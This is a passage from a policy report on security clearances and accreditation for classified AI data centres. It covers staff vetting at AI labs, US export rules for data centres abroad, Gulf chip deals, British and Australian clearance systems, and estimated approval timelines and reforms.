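Just Security proposes a compromise in which a laboratory looks more closely at people with more access and bases its decisions on their contacts and conduct. The idea comes from the rules on military technology, under some of which nationality alone doesn't bar an employee. A researcher who visits her parents in Shanghai every year would have to explain her trips, and could keep her job if her explanation was credible.

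The compromise depends on employees being honest about their contacts, which Ding was not. It would also affect immigrants most, since someone who grew up in Shanghai will know more people there than someone from Ohio. Even so, employees could address a concern by explaining a contact or ending a business relationship, which would not help them under a ban based on citizenship.

### Help from the government

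Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, allows national security agencies to help willing AI companies vet their staff, but it doesn't set out a procedure. A laboratory could send an agency the names of employees who had agreed to a check. The agency would search its intelligence files and reply with a recommendation, without revealing the evidence, and the laboratory would decide.

Just Security argues that this would ease the conflict with California law, because the sensitive material would stay with the government. It also suggests that Congress could override the state's procedural requirements for a narrow set of AI jobs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda based on the views of more than 20 AI and security leaders. The agenda includes vetting for sensitive AI access, but not among the ten areas those leaders rated most important. Nevo's *A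 Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes personnel security one of five parts of a proposed national programme.

A laboratory could go further by seeking a facility clearance. The staff responsible for its model weights could then go through a full government investigation and continuous vetting, and its cleared security staff could receive classified warnings about who was targeting the company. This would fill the largest gap in private vetting.

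But a company can't get a clearance just to have its staff vetted, and the citizenship rule would exclude many of the laboratory's researchers. A clearance governs only access to classified information. Unless the laboratory required one for handling model weights, an uncleared engineer could still copy them.

A clearance would therefore suit a small group, such as the head of security and a dozen custodians. Thiergart and colleagues also mention the possibility of new legislation. Congress could, for example, let the government investigate people who handle the weights of the most capable models, even if they do no classified work.

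### Privacy and fairness

Unlike DCSA, an employer sets the salaries and decides the promotions of the people it vets. If a laboratory's own form includes the SF-86's questions about debts, drug use and mental health, employees may worry that managers will see their answers, or that the company will use them against anyone who criticises its safety practices. A laboratory could reduce this risk by giving the files to a separate team that tells managers only whether a person has passed.

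Employees would also have weaker protection against mistakes, because nothing guarantees them the statement of reasons and the hearing that DCSA's applicants can get. Government help might make this worse. A company that receives a secret warning about an engineer has little reason to defend her, and she can't rebut evidence that neither she nor her employer has seen. The agency could give her an unclassified summary and let an independent reviewer hear her answer, but this would slow the process and might sometimes reveal a source.

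Federal law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a laboratory that treats all Chinese-born staff as suspects could be sued. Rules that apply to everyone carry less of this risk. Examples include a limit on how many documents one person can copy and a requirement that two people be present in the hall that houses the model weights.

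## Approving AI data centres in other countries

Only companies in the United States can hold a US facility clearance, so DCSA could not clear an Emirati firm that wanted to host American AI. But the leading AI chips are American designs, and the Commerce Department can block their export or require the buyer to guard the site and vet its staff and customers. The host country may also have its own clearance system, which determines whether the site can hold that country's secrets.

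Export reviews are meant to keep computing power away from China and other restricted countries. A data centre could pass one without employing anyone who holds a security clearance, so passing doesn't make a site fit for classified work.

### The 2024 programme for trusted data centres

In October 2024, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, created the Data Center Validated End User programme. A data centre that passed one thorough review could receive chips without a new licence for each export. The programme covered countries where chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China.

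According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), applicants had to describe the guards, monitoring and access rules at every site that would house the chips. They also submitted plans for vetting staff, protecting the network, responding to incidents and keeping banned suppliers out. They had to list current and potential customers, estimate how much computing power each type of use needed, and disclose any dealings with organisations on US blacklists.

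A company could not qualify on its own, because the host government also had to promise the US government that the technology would be safe. According to BIS's background note, the decision was made by a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, chaired by Commerce.

Successful applicants got a letter listing what they could import and the conditions, which BIS tailored to the risk. They had to report to BIS twice a year and agree to on-site reviews by US officials, who could look for misuse of the computing power as well as missing chips.

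In January 2025 the Biden administration added much more exact standards as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets them out, and several resemble the rules for classified work:

- **Ownership.** Officials would look for Chinese influence using the factors in the US manual for cleared contractors.
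- **Building.** Server areas could have no windows. The site needed a roving patrol around the clock, or intrusion sensors and a response within 15 minutes.
- **Staff.** Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not have unescorted access. People who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting.
- **Inspection.** An accredited outside assessor had to attest every year that the site met federal cybersecurity controls.

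The standards also restricted how fast the weights of the most advanced models could leave a data centre. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about half a megabit per second, close to the stricter limits that companies might choose under the SL5 draft.

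BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and abolished the validated end user programme for data centres at the same time.

### What applies in late 2026

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and focuses on who uses the chips. BIS's *News and Updates* says it is meant to stop restricted companies from using data centres in third countries to rent the computing power they can't import. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

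A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another restricted country, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

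Linked sites count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected data centres. Those chips would be of little use for training one very large model but might be enough to run smaller ones.

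Suppliers have to do much of the checking. They must find out how the data centre vets its customers, and if it won't provide enough information, the law presumes that they know of a forbidden use. Suppliers have a reason to avoid hard questions that could lose them a sale, but they risk a penalty if they ignore signs of a forbidden use. The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that later begins serving restricted customers above the threshold needs BIS's permission, even for chips it has already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

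Exports of advanced AI chips to some countries need a licence whoever the customers are. This applied to about 40 countries before November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

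The United States therefore no longer has a general security standard for foreign AI data centres. BIS can still attach conditions to a licence where one is required. In Britain or Australia, a site with no restricted customers can normally import the chips without any US review of its guards or staff. The November rule also removed the export control on the weights of the most advanced models, and with it the limits on where companies could store them.

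### Security conditions in the Gulf

The largest projects under individually negotiated conditions are in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In September 2025, Microsoft got licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 NVIDIA A100 chips to the UAE, on top of 21,500 under earlier licences. In November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor.

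The US government has not published the requirements it set for the sale of AI chips to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, people familiar with the deals told Bloomberg that the agreements with the two countries include terms against diverting technology to adversaries, but would not describe the conditions on the chips. G42 had earlier promised to divest from the Chinese company Huawei, and Humain has said it won't buy Huawei's equipment.

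Most of the public detail comes from the companies. G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with restricted access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and separation from other systems. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) reports that the environment is approved under BIS guidelines. G42 has also announced plans to build systems that verify the chips' location continuously and track their use cryptographically, which would give officials better evidence than an occasional visit.

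Saudi Arabia's KAUST university uses the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, with the US Commerce Department's approval, as an outside verifier for the AI chips in its Shaheen III supercomputer. Alvarez & Marsal argues in *Verifying the Stack* (2026) that future projects should also have an outside verifier, and presents KAUST and G42 as proof that strict controls are compatible with fast machines.

The white paper discloses that the firm would benefit from this proposal, and that its team helped design G42's environment while at another firm. The firm's staff therefore worked on both of the paper's main examples. Shaheen III's rank as the world's 22nd fastest supercomputer shows that the controls didn't severely limit its performance, but doesn't show whether they would catch a determined thief. The paper leaves open who should accredit verifiers, how to handle their conflicts of interest and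 who is liable if they miss something.

In July 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the Emirati government, eight American technology companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips there without a licence. The November rule keeps an exception for approved companies. G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. If the two companies haven't become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their approvals.

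Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Pentagon and the Energy Department, which sat on the committee for the 2024 programme, have no formal role. BIS considers each applicant's record and ability to comply, but the rule contains no list of required guards, staff checks or inspections. BIS has an export control officer in the country, and the two governments may have privately agreed on stricter terms. But without a licence, BIS lacks the document it usually uses to set conditions for each new shipment.

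### Britain's clearances

Britain's facility security clearance covers a company at a particular site, so it settles both whether the company is eligible and whether it can store classified material there, which the United States decides separately. A company needs this clearance to hold information classified secret or above on its own premises. As in the United States, the company needs a sponsor, which can be the government body that awards the contract or a contractor further up the chain.

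Most staff vetting goes through United Kingdom Security Vetting, a government service. Employers first carry out a baseline check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions, which is not itself a clearance. The main levels above it are:

| Level | Typical use |
|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work close to public figures or at sites that terrorists might attack |
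| Security Check | Regular, unsupervised access to secret information |
| Developed Vetting | Regular, unsupervised access to top secret information |

Security Check covers criminal, credit and security service records. Developed Vetting adds a detailed interview and a closer look at finances, and investigators may also speak to referees. A technician who worked alone in a top secret AI hall would need Developed Vetting.

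### Australia's system and its Top Secret cloud

Australian companies can apply to the Defence Industry Security Program without a sponsor or a contract, so they avoid the circular problem that American newcomers face. Membership has four levels, from entry level to top secret, and a company can hold different levels for its staff, premises and computer systems. For example, a software firm whose engineers work only in government buildings can have highly cleared staff without building a secure room.

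The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency grants most personnel clearances. Its Baseline level covers protected information, a grade below secret. Negative Vetting 1 covers secret information, and Negative Vetting 2 covers top secret information. ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, has been taking over responsibility for the highest clearances, which cover the most sensitive material.

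The Hosting Certification Framework applies to data centre and cloud providers that hold protected government data or run systems shared across government. It focuses on ownership and supply chains, because a provider that was trustworthy when it signed the contract might later change owners. "Strategic" certification, the higher grade, lets the government set conditions on ownership and control. "Assured" certification relies on safeguards such as financial penalties if a change of ownership harms the government's interests.

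Australia and Britain have published vetting targets that are shorter than the average waits of American contractors. Australia's agency has aimed to complete Baseline vetting in 20 business days, Negative Vetting 1 in 70 and Negative Vetting 2 in 100. In 2023, Britain's service was aiming to complete a Security Check in 25 days and Developed Vetting in 95. These are targets, not actual times, and Britain's service had been missing its own badly, so they don't show that either system is faster than the American one.

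Australia's Top Secret cloud needs all of these kinds of approval. In July 2024 the government announced that Amazon Web Services would build it through an Australian subsidiary, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over a decade. It will serve the intelligence agencies and the military from three data centres in undisclosed locations, and the plan was to have it running by 2027.

Under Australia's general rules, staff with access to the data need top secret clearances. ASIO certifies the buildings, which must meet the strictest of five physical security grades, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence agency, accredits areas for compartmented intelligence. The Directorate's head, or a delegate, authorises top secret computer systems. The Directorate is also buying the cloud, so it wants the system to be secure but may also want to avoid delays.

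Amazon's experience of building classified clouds for US agencies presumably helped it win the Australian work, but its American approvals don't replace the Australian ones. An American engineer with a top secret clearance could advise on the design but would need Australia's agreement before seeing Australian secrets.

### Whether allies accept each other's decisions

The three systems differ most in who can start the process and in how they treat foreign citizens.

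| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | A company with a sponsor | A company with a sponsor | Any eligible Australian business |
| Who pays | The government pays for contractors' investigations; the company pays for its own security | The company pays for its site's security | Membership is free; the company pays for its own security and the clearances it sponsors |
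| Foreign citizens | Rare, limited access, never to top secret | Possible, depending on the job and years of UK residence | Only with a rare waiver |

Britain's flexibility could matter a lot to an AI company with international staff. An Indian researcher who has lived in London for ten years might be able to get British clearance, but could not get full clearance in the United States or, normally, in Australia.

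The allies have security agreements under which one government can ask another to confirm that a company or person is cleared, then share specific information for a specific purpose. They don't automatically accept each other's clearances. If Larkfield needed a British subcontractor to see secret American files, US officials would ask Britain for that confirmation instead of investigating the firm themselves. They would also have to approve sending the files to Britain.

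This saves a second background investigation, but a clearance from one country still isn't automatically valid in another. The rule that intelligence agencies must accept each other's SCIFs applies only to American agencies. Since 2024 the three countries have also let approved companies exchange much military technology without export licences, but this exemption doesn't give an engineer a clearance or authorise a computer system.

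### The strikes of March 2026

Most of the physical rules for SCIFs and foreign data centres are meant to stop people from getting in, listening in or taking something out. Locks, staff vetting and guards who arrive within 15 minutes can help with this, but they could not have stopped the drones that hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE or the strike that damaged another in Bahrain.

Under the 2025 export standards, operators had to analyse threats that might "damage assets", so a thorough operator would have considered an attack from the air. But none of the specific measures the standards required would have stopped one. Air defence is the host government's job, and a company can do little except choose its location carefully and keep a working copy of the system far away.

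A backup site can keep the service running if the main site is bombed, but to take over immediately it needs its own copy of the model weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them. If the work is classified, the backup site also needs its own accreditation.

The United States still eased restrictions on chip exports to the UAE four months after the strikes. In the July rule, it praised the country's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, but did not mention the strikes. The decision may be sensible, but it was based on the UAE's reliability as a partner, which is a separate matter from whether its data centres are safe.

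### Whether to build abroad

Supporters of building abroad argue that other countries will get AI data centres anyway. If American companies don't supply them, Huawei may, and Washington would then have no say over their security or customers. Alvarez & Marsal point out that Huawei extended its AI cloud service to nine more countries in April 2026, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Gulf states also have capital to spend, and G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI.

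Opponents worry that the chips or their computing power will reach China. Alvarez & Marsal cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. This is strong evidence that buyers evade export controls, but weaker evidence against approving large, closely watched sites. Thousands of chips missing from a Gulf campus would be easier to notice than the same number passing through small resellers. Remote access is harder to detect because the chips never leave the site.

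The host government's power over the site is harder to deal with. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and a member of its ruling family. That degree of foreign control would rule out a US facility clearance until officials had agreed measures to limit it. Export control rules allow it, and depend on the two countries staying on good terms. A host government can change its policy, pressure local staff or seize a building, and an American inspector could do little more than report it.

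These risks matter less for chips than for model weights. The United States can stop sending chips and spare parts to a partner it no longer trusts, and the chips already there will become outdated, but it can't take back a copied model. Washington could therefore allow large data centres abroad while keeping the most capable models in the United States or in countries with clearance systems it trusts. But a data centre can't run a model without a copy of its weights, so foreign customers who wanted the newest models would have to use them over a network or wait.

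## How long the whole sequence takes

The government publishes times for some of the reviews but not for the whole sequence, so a newcomer has to add them up. For Larkfield, the invented cloud company, the total is about 14 months if the steps overlap as much as possible and almost two and a half years if they don't.

### Which steps can overlap

None of the steps can start without a sponsor. After that, the facility clearance cannot be granted until the foreign-ownership review is complete and the key managers are cleared, and accreditation cannot be granted until the hall is finished.

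It is less clear how far the other steps can overlap. Federal rules let officials vet ordinary employees while they are still examining the company. But MITRE describes the company's approval as a condition for submitting any employees for vetting, using classified facilities and connecting to classified networks. MITRE also heard that some DCSA regions want the space fully approved before a company submits its system for authorisation, the last step, while others let the two reviews run in parallel.

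Larkfield might be able to plan and build the hall during the foreign-ownership review if its sponsor and the accrediting official agree. But if officials then refused the clearance, Larkfield would own an expensive secure hall that it couldn't use for classified work.

### Two schedules

The schedules use 280 days for the foreign-ownership review, 12 or 18 months for accreditation, 64 days for the system's authorisation and 243 days for an engineer's top secret clearance.

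| Schedule | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Full overlap, 12-month accreditation | The longer of 280 and 365, plus 64 | 429 |
| No overlap, 18-month accreditation | 280 + 548 + 64 | 892 |

In the first schedule, the foreign-ownership review and the accreditation start on the same day, and the accreditation finishes last. In the second, each step starts only after the previous one ends. Both schedules assume that the engineers get their clearances during the accreditation, so vetting them adds no time. If vetting were also a separate step in the sequence, the second schedule would grow to 1,135 days.

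Both schedules start when Larkfield submits its declaration of foreign ties, so they leave out the search for a sponsor. They hold only if Larkfield writes its security plan during the accreditation and no office sends anything back for correction. The accreditation period probably excludes most of the construction, so the schedules suit a company that converts an existing hall better than one that builds on empty land.

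The figures also describe different groups. The 40 weeks probably reflect harder cases than most, and the 64 days are for systems that DCSA authorises, which do not include Larkfield's. The 12 to 18 months are a rule of thumb from the contractors, who attribute the delay to a backlog at a single accrediting organisation in their slides in the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes, so another accreditor might be faster. The totals therefore illustrate how the steps combine, and a real company could take much more or less time.

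The shorter schedule is also optimistic because it uses the longer of two average durations, which tends to underestimate the wait when two uncertain steps run side by side. Suppose the foreign-ownership review is equally likely to take 140 or 420 days, and the accreditation 265 or 465. The averages are still 280 and 365 days, but Larkfield has to wait for both steps to finish. Over the four possible combinations, that takes 404 days on average, 39 more than the average accreditation.

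### When the engineers become the limiting step

In the shorter schedule, an engineer's 243 days fit easily within the accreditation, as long as Larkfield submits her for clearance by day 186, so that she is ready on day 429. Joan Petrie, whom Larkfield chose at the start, would be ready in time, but a replacement for a colleague who resigned in month eight would not.

The clearances become the limiting step if Larkfield can't submit its engineers for clearance until the company itself has approval. The first engineers would then be ready on day 523 (280 + 243), and the finished hall would stand idle for 94 days. If the official also wanted cleared staff in place before starting on the system, the total would rise to 587 days. The choice of clearance figure makes little difference. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for the fastest 90% of contractors'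 cases in late 2025, which would bring day 523 forward to day 507. None of these figures includes the extra wait for access to SCI.

A newcomer with only American owners may not be much faster. Its foreign-ownership review should be short, but its key managers still need clearances before the company can get its own. If they submit their forms on day 45, the deadline, an average top secret case would finish around day 288. DCSA can grant an interim clearance, but the company can't count on it.

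The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of the people the government vets start work before the final decision, after a preliminary one based on the first few checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for this estimate. Starting early helps offices that have unclassified work for new staff to do. Petrie could configure test servers in Larkfield's ordinary data centre, but she would need at least an interim clearance to work on the classified servers.

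### How the queue sets the wait

Clearance times depend heavily on how many cases are already in the queue. Under Little's law, the average time a case spends in the system over a long period equals the average number of cases pending divided by the average number finished per day. If a barber has an average of six customers in the shop and finishes four an hour, the average customer is there for an hour and a half.

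The Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA had 100,696 investigations pending at the end of March 2026. It also reported 399,000 initial cases at the secret level and 142,000 at the top secret level over four quarters, or about 1,480 a day in total. Dividing the pending investigations by that daily rate, an application of Little's law, gives an estimated average of 68 days per investigation. The actual averages for that quarter, which the council published later, were 61 days at the secret level and 108 at the top secret level, or 73 days weighted by volume.

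Part of that match may be luck, because the council doesn't specify whether its volume counts cases that DCSA opened or finished. The queue shrank by about 114,000 over the year, so if the volume counts new cases, DCSA must have finished about 655,000, and the prediction drops to 56 days.

Suppose AI companies submitted 10,000 engineers for top secret clearances at once. If DCSA could spread the work over all its investigators, everyone behind them in the queue would wait about a week longer. If only the investigators who handle top secret cases could do the work, at about 390 cases a day, the delay would be 26 days.

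Adjudication could be a much bigger problem. In February, about 3,000 top secret cases for contractors were waiting for an adjudicator, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. That phase took an average of 126 days in ClearanceJobs' summer figures. Together, the two figures imply about 24 decisions a day. At that rate, deciding cases for 10,000 engineers would take about 417 days, while 200 engineers from one company would add only about eight days. The estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different months and DCSA could move adjudicators from other work. Even at twice the rate, the 10,000 cases would take about seven months.

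A permanent rise in demand delays investigations more than a single surge of the same size, because the queue keeps growing. If new cases exceeded DCSA's capacity by 5%, the wait for an investigation would lengthen by about 18 days every year until DCSA hired more people or worked faster.

Demand surged in 2026, and DCSA told contractors that requests for initial investigations, including those from industry, had been high since February. By the April–June quarter, the queue had reached 121,000 or 152,000 investigations, depending on which count is used. At 1,480 cases a day, that implies a wait of 82 or 103 days.

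The reported times still fell that quarter, to 57 days at the secret level and 82 at the top secret level. DCSA may have been finishing more cases per day, but the averages also leave out unfinished cases, including the newest arrivals. For this reason, the council treats the size of the queue as an early sign of future waiting times. Times also fell as the queue shrank in 2025, when DCSA cut it by 56%. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), top secret-level investigations became 50 days faster in the last three months of that year alone.

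### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person needs to finish them. METR counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

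| Schedule | Days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 429 | 3.9 | 15 times |
| Engineers wait for the company's approval | 523 | 4.8 | 27 times |
| No overlap | 892 | 8.1 | About 280 times |

The last row assumes that the trend continues for two and a half years, which it may not. But METR has already measured a large increase. The best models could handle tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and, on a newer and harder set of tasks, up to 27 hours by November 2026. A company that began the slower schedule in March 2025 would not open its hall until August 2027.

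Larkfield can build the hall, wait for the accreditation and pick the best model available when it submits the system for authorisation. The model would then be about two months older on opening day, or a little over half a doubling out of date, compared with four doublings if Larkfield chose it on the first day. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had followed it with Fable 5.2 by November. At that pace, a two-month review fits between releases, while the shorter schedule as a whole would span almost three releases.

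The hall itself is harder to change. Larkfield has to decide early how much power and cooling to bring through the walls, based on the chips it expects to install. In 2024 NVIDIA announced that it would release new AI chips every year. At that rate, at least one new generation would arrive during the shorter schedule and two during the longer one. By the time the hall is accredited, it could be unable to cool the chips Larkfield wants to buy.

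Companies can build commercial data centres in much less time than either schedule takes. NVIDIA reported in October 2024 that xAI had built its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis in 122 days, although it added that systems of that size usually take many months or years. But a company working at that speed would spend most of the shorter schedule waiting for officials.

### Whether clearance is the main constraint

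*The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), The Next Web's report on the project by CoreWeave and Leidos, argues: "The constraint here is not chips. It is clearance." The article uses "clearance" broadly, to include accredited buildings and cleared staff. It notes that CoreWeave already had more than a gigawatt of power in use and contracts for over 3.5 gigawatts, of which the classified cloud would need only a tiny share. CoreWeave lacks places where it may legally put servers for classified work.

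That is a good argument about a company with plenty of chips and power, but a review delays a project only if a faster review would let it open sooner. The Next Web also reports that CoreWeave and Leidos had not yet signed definitive agreements. Without a contract and money from Congress, CoreWeave couldn't open the classified cloud even with every approval.

Power and construction matter more for a company that has to build from nothing. Vincent (2026), in *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase*, identifies capital, power and the right to build as the industry's main issues, though he is writing about commercial sites. If Larkfield had to wait three years for a grid connection, it could finish even the slower schedule months before the connection was ready. If it converted a hall that already had power, the reviews would probably take longer than the building work.

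The agency that wants the work can cause delays too. One company told MITRE that the guide to what was classified on its project arrived six months after the award, and that it then had to rebuild everything it had designed. Faster clearance or accreditation reviews wouldn't have prevented that delay. MITRE also blames shortages of staff and money, and procurement officials who bring in security experts too late.

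Solid evidence shows that security reviews delay classified work in general. Besides the stalled SCIF accreditations, MITRE describes waits of more than a year for a connection to the Pentagon's secret network. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported that the federal cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September. Clearances were only part of CISA's staffing problem, since it was trying to replace staff it had lost in cuts the year before.

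None of these cases involves an AI data hall. No company or agency appears to have shown publicly that a security review alone kept an AI hall idle after its chips, power, funding and contract were in place. Such a case may have gone unreported, because agencies rarely publish the dates of classified approvals and contractors have little to gain from embarrassing their customers.

Clearance is most likely to be the main constraint for a newcomer with a signed contract and a hall that already has power. Amazon already runs classified clouds for US agencies, so it can skip much of the sequence when it adds another hall. Larkfield has to go through all of it and could lose the contract to Amazon in the meantime.

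## Ways to shorten the reviews, and what each gives up

Two changes recommended by MITRE could reduce delays without letting in any company that DCSA would otherwise refuse. DCSA returns about two-thirds of company packages as incomplete, so MITRE recommends software that finds the errors before a company applies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has prototypes of such a tool, called TurboFCL. MITRE also wants agencies to prepare the DD-254 by the time they call for bids, so that newcomers have a basis for sponsorship. Nobody knows yet how much time these changes would save, and MITRE recommends a study that compares TurboFCL with filling in the package by hand.

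These are two of MITRE's 155 recommendations. Most of the proposals from MITRE and others that would save more time would also add some risk.

### Renting classified space and systems

A company that rents an accredited room and an authorised system can avoid much of the work behind the last two approvals. Congress set up a pilot for this in section 874 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026). The pilot is for small businesses, universities and newcomers to defence. A provider takes the room and the system through the reviews, and many tenants share both. Each tenant still needs a facility clearance and cleared staff.

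At the March meeting, DCSA's representative, Allyson Renzella, described a design for secret-level sites that store no data. Tenants would connect to existing classified networks or new clouds, all under one authorisation. This would suit a firm whose engineers need to read secret files and exchange messages. Larkfield needs racks of servers, so it would have to rent space in a classified data centre or build on a classified cloud such as Amazon's. Amazon is offering contractors and other organisations up to $20 million in credits over three years to move secret work to its cloud, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*. The credits reduce the initial cost, but a contractor that builds everything on Amazon's services may find it expensive to switch providers later.

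Jeffrey Spinnanger, the Pentagon's representative, said that shared infrastructure addresses aspects of "probably upwards of 70%" of MITRE's recommendations. The Information Security Oversight Office's minutes record this as a claim that it will resolve up to 70% of the issues. Spinnanger did not explain the figure, which is plausible only if partial help counts. Of the 74 challenges MITRE lists, 12 concern foreign ownership and 11 concern procurement, and renting space at a shared site does little about either. Even if shared sites solved all of the other 51, that would be 69%, and the 51 include an outdated handbook and slow transfers of personnel clearances.

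Shared sites also put many targets in one place. Suppose 50 small companies each have their own room, and each room has a 2% chance of a serious breach per year. A shared site might have only a 1% chance, because it can afford better guards and full-time cybersecurity staff.

| | 50 separate rooms | One shared site |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies exposed per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all 50 are exposed in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |

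The shared site exposes half as many companies on average, but a breach there could expose all 50 at once. Spies would also try harder to get into a site that holds so many companies' secrets. If their extra effort doubled the chance of a breach, the shared site would no longer expose fewer companies on average.

Defenders of shared sites can argue that the alternative is often weak. MITRE found that small firms commonly leave cybersecurity to someone trained in physical security or another job, which risks misconfigured systems and late software updates. A provider can also put tenants on separate hardware, so an intruder who reaches one tenant doesn't automatically reach the others.

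Supervising the tenants could be a problem. Companies that see classified information only at other sites can be supervised by a DCSA centre set up in 2019. Collins (2026), in *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*, reports that GAO's focus groups complained that the centre has too few staff and does little to reduce risk. If the pilot succeeds, the centre will have many more companies to supervise.

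MITRE also worries that providers could end up "picking winners" by renting scarce space to the highest bidder. It suggests requiring providers to set aside rooms where companies can read classified calls for bids and write proposals.

### Accepting approvals that already exist

Intelligence agencies are already supposed to accept each other's SCIFs. MITRE wants the Secretary of War to bring this practice to the Pentagon by ordering every military department to accept any SCIF that already has Pentagon accreditation. An official who refused would have to justify the refusal in writing, and a central body would settle disputes. Anyone who wanted to build a new SCIF would have to explain why an existing one wouldn't meet their needs.

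MITRE also proposes a register of accredited rooms, with their general location, classification level and spare capacity. The register would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, so MITRE would keep it on a top secret network and limit what each user can see. Without access to that network, Larkfield would depend on its customer to search the register. For AI, the register would also have to list power and cooling.

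It is unclear how rare sharing is. MITRE calls it uncommon, but also reports that 67% of companies in its questionnaire had an active agreement to share a SCIF. The long wait for new agreements may be a bigger problem than a shortage of them. Sharing a room also doesn't guarantee access to its networks. MITRE describes cleared staff who could enter a shared SCIF but couldn't log in, because each military department has its own network settings and approval process.

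Transfers of people are quicker, at least inside the Pentagon. DCSA takes about two days to accept someone who moves to a job at the same or a lower level, according to the Performance Accountability Council. For moves between intelligence agencies, ODNI is developing a system called TORIS to exchange vetting records, but it was still at an early stage in March.

Reciprocity gives up the chance for a second agency to catch what the first one missed, such as a hidden microphone or an undeclared debt. Supporters can reply that SCIFs still get periodic reinspections and cleared people remain under continuous vetting. A second full review also takes inspectors away from rooms that nobody has examined yet. A new customer may still have good grounds to object, for example if its material is more sensitive than anything the room has held before, and MITRE's proposal would allow that objection.

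### Letting companies approve their own sites

Self-approval of open storage areas began in January 2026 and required no new policy. Renzella explained that government policy had always allowed it, but people assumed otherwise after the wording disappeared from the contractors' manual. She and an industry representative both said early reports were good, but neither gave figures.

DCSA no longer inspects each room before classified material goes in, so the company doesn't have to wait, but a badly installed alarm might go unnoticed until DCSA's next visit.

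MITRE wants to extend self-approval to whole sites. A company that already has a clearance must submit another package for each new site, although most of the contents are the same. One large contractor calculated that approval took between 1 and 17 months, and a little over seven months on average.

Under MITRE's proposal, a company could assess a new site itself if its headquarters had been cleared for more than five years and DCSA had recognised its security as especially good. The site would get interim approval at once, and DCSA would audit it within two years. If the site failed the audit, DCSA would immediately suspend all the company's interim approvals, and the company would lose the right to assess its own sites for five years.

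MITRE calls this a low-risk change but gives no data on how often trusted companies' sites fail inspections. The penalty may also be too severe to work well. One failed audit would stop work at all the company's other interim sites, even sound ones, so inspectors would be under pressure to pass a doubtful site if important programmes depended on the others. A penalty limited to the failed site and future applications would be easier to enforce.

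The proposal would mainly help established contractors. Larkfield could not use it for at least five years, but might benefit indirectly if DCSA had fewer duplicate packages to process.

### Letting people start early

Preliminary decisions let people start work once an agency has checked the form, the fingerprints and the few records most likely to reveal a problem. The Performance Accountability Council's targets for the end of fiscal 2028 are 45 days for most high-risk jobs, which include those with top secret access, and 25 days for most moderate-risk ones.

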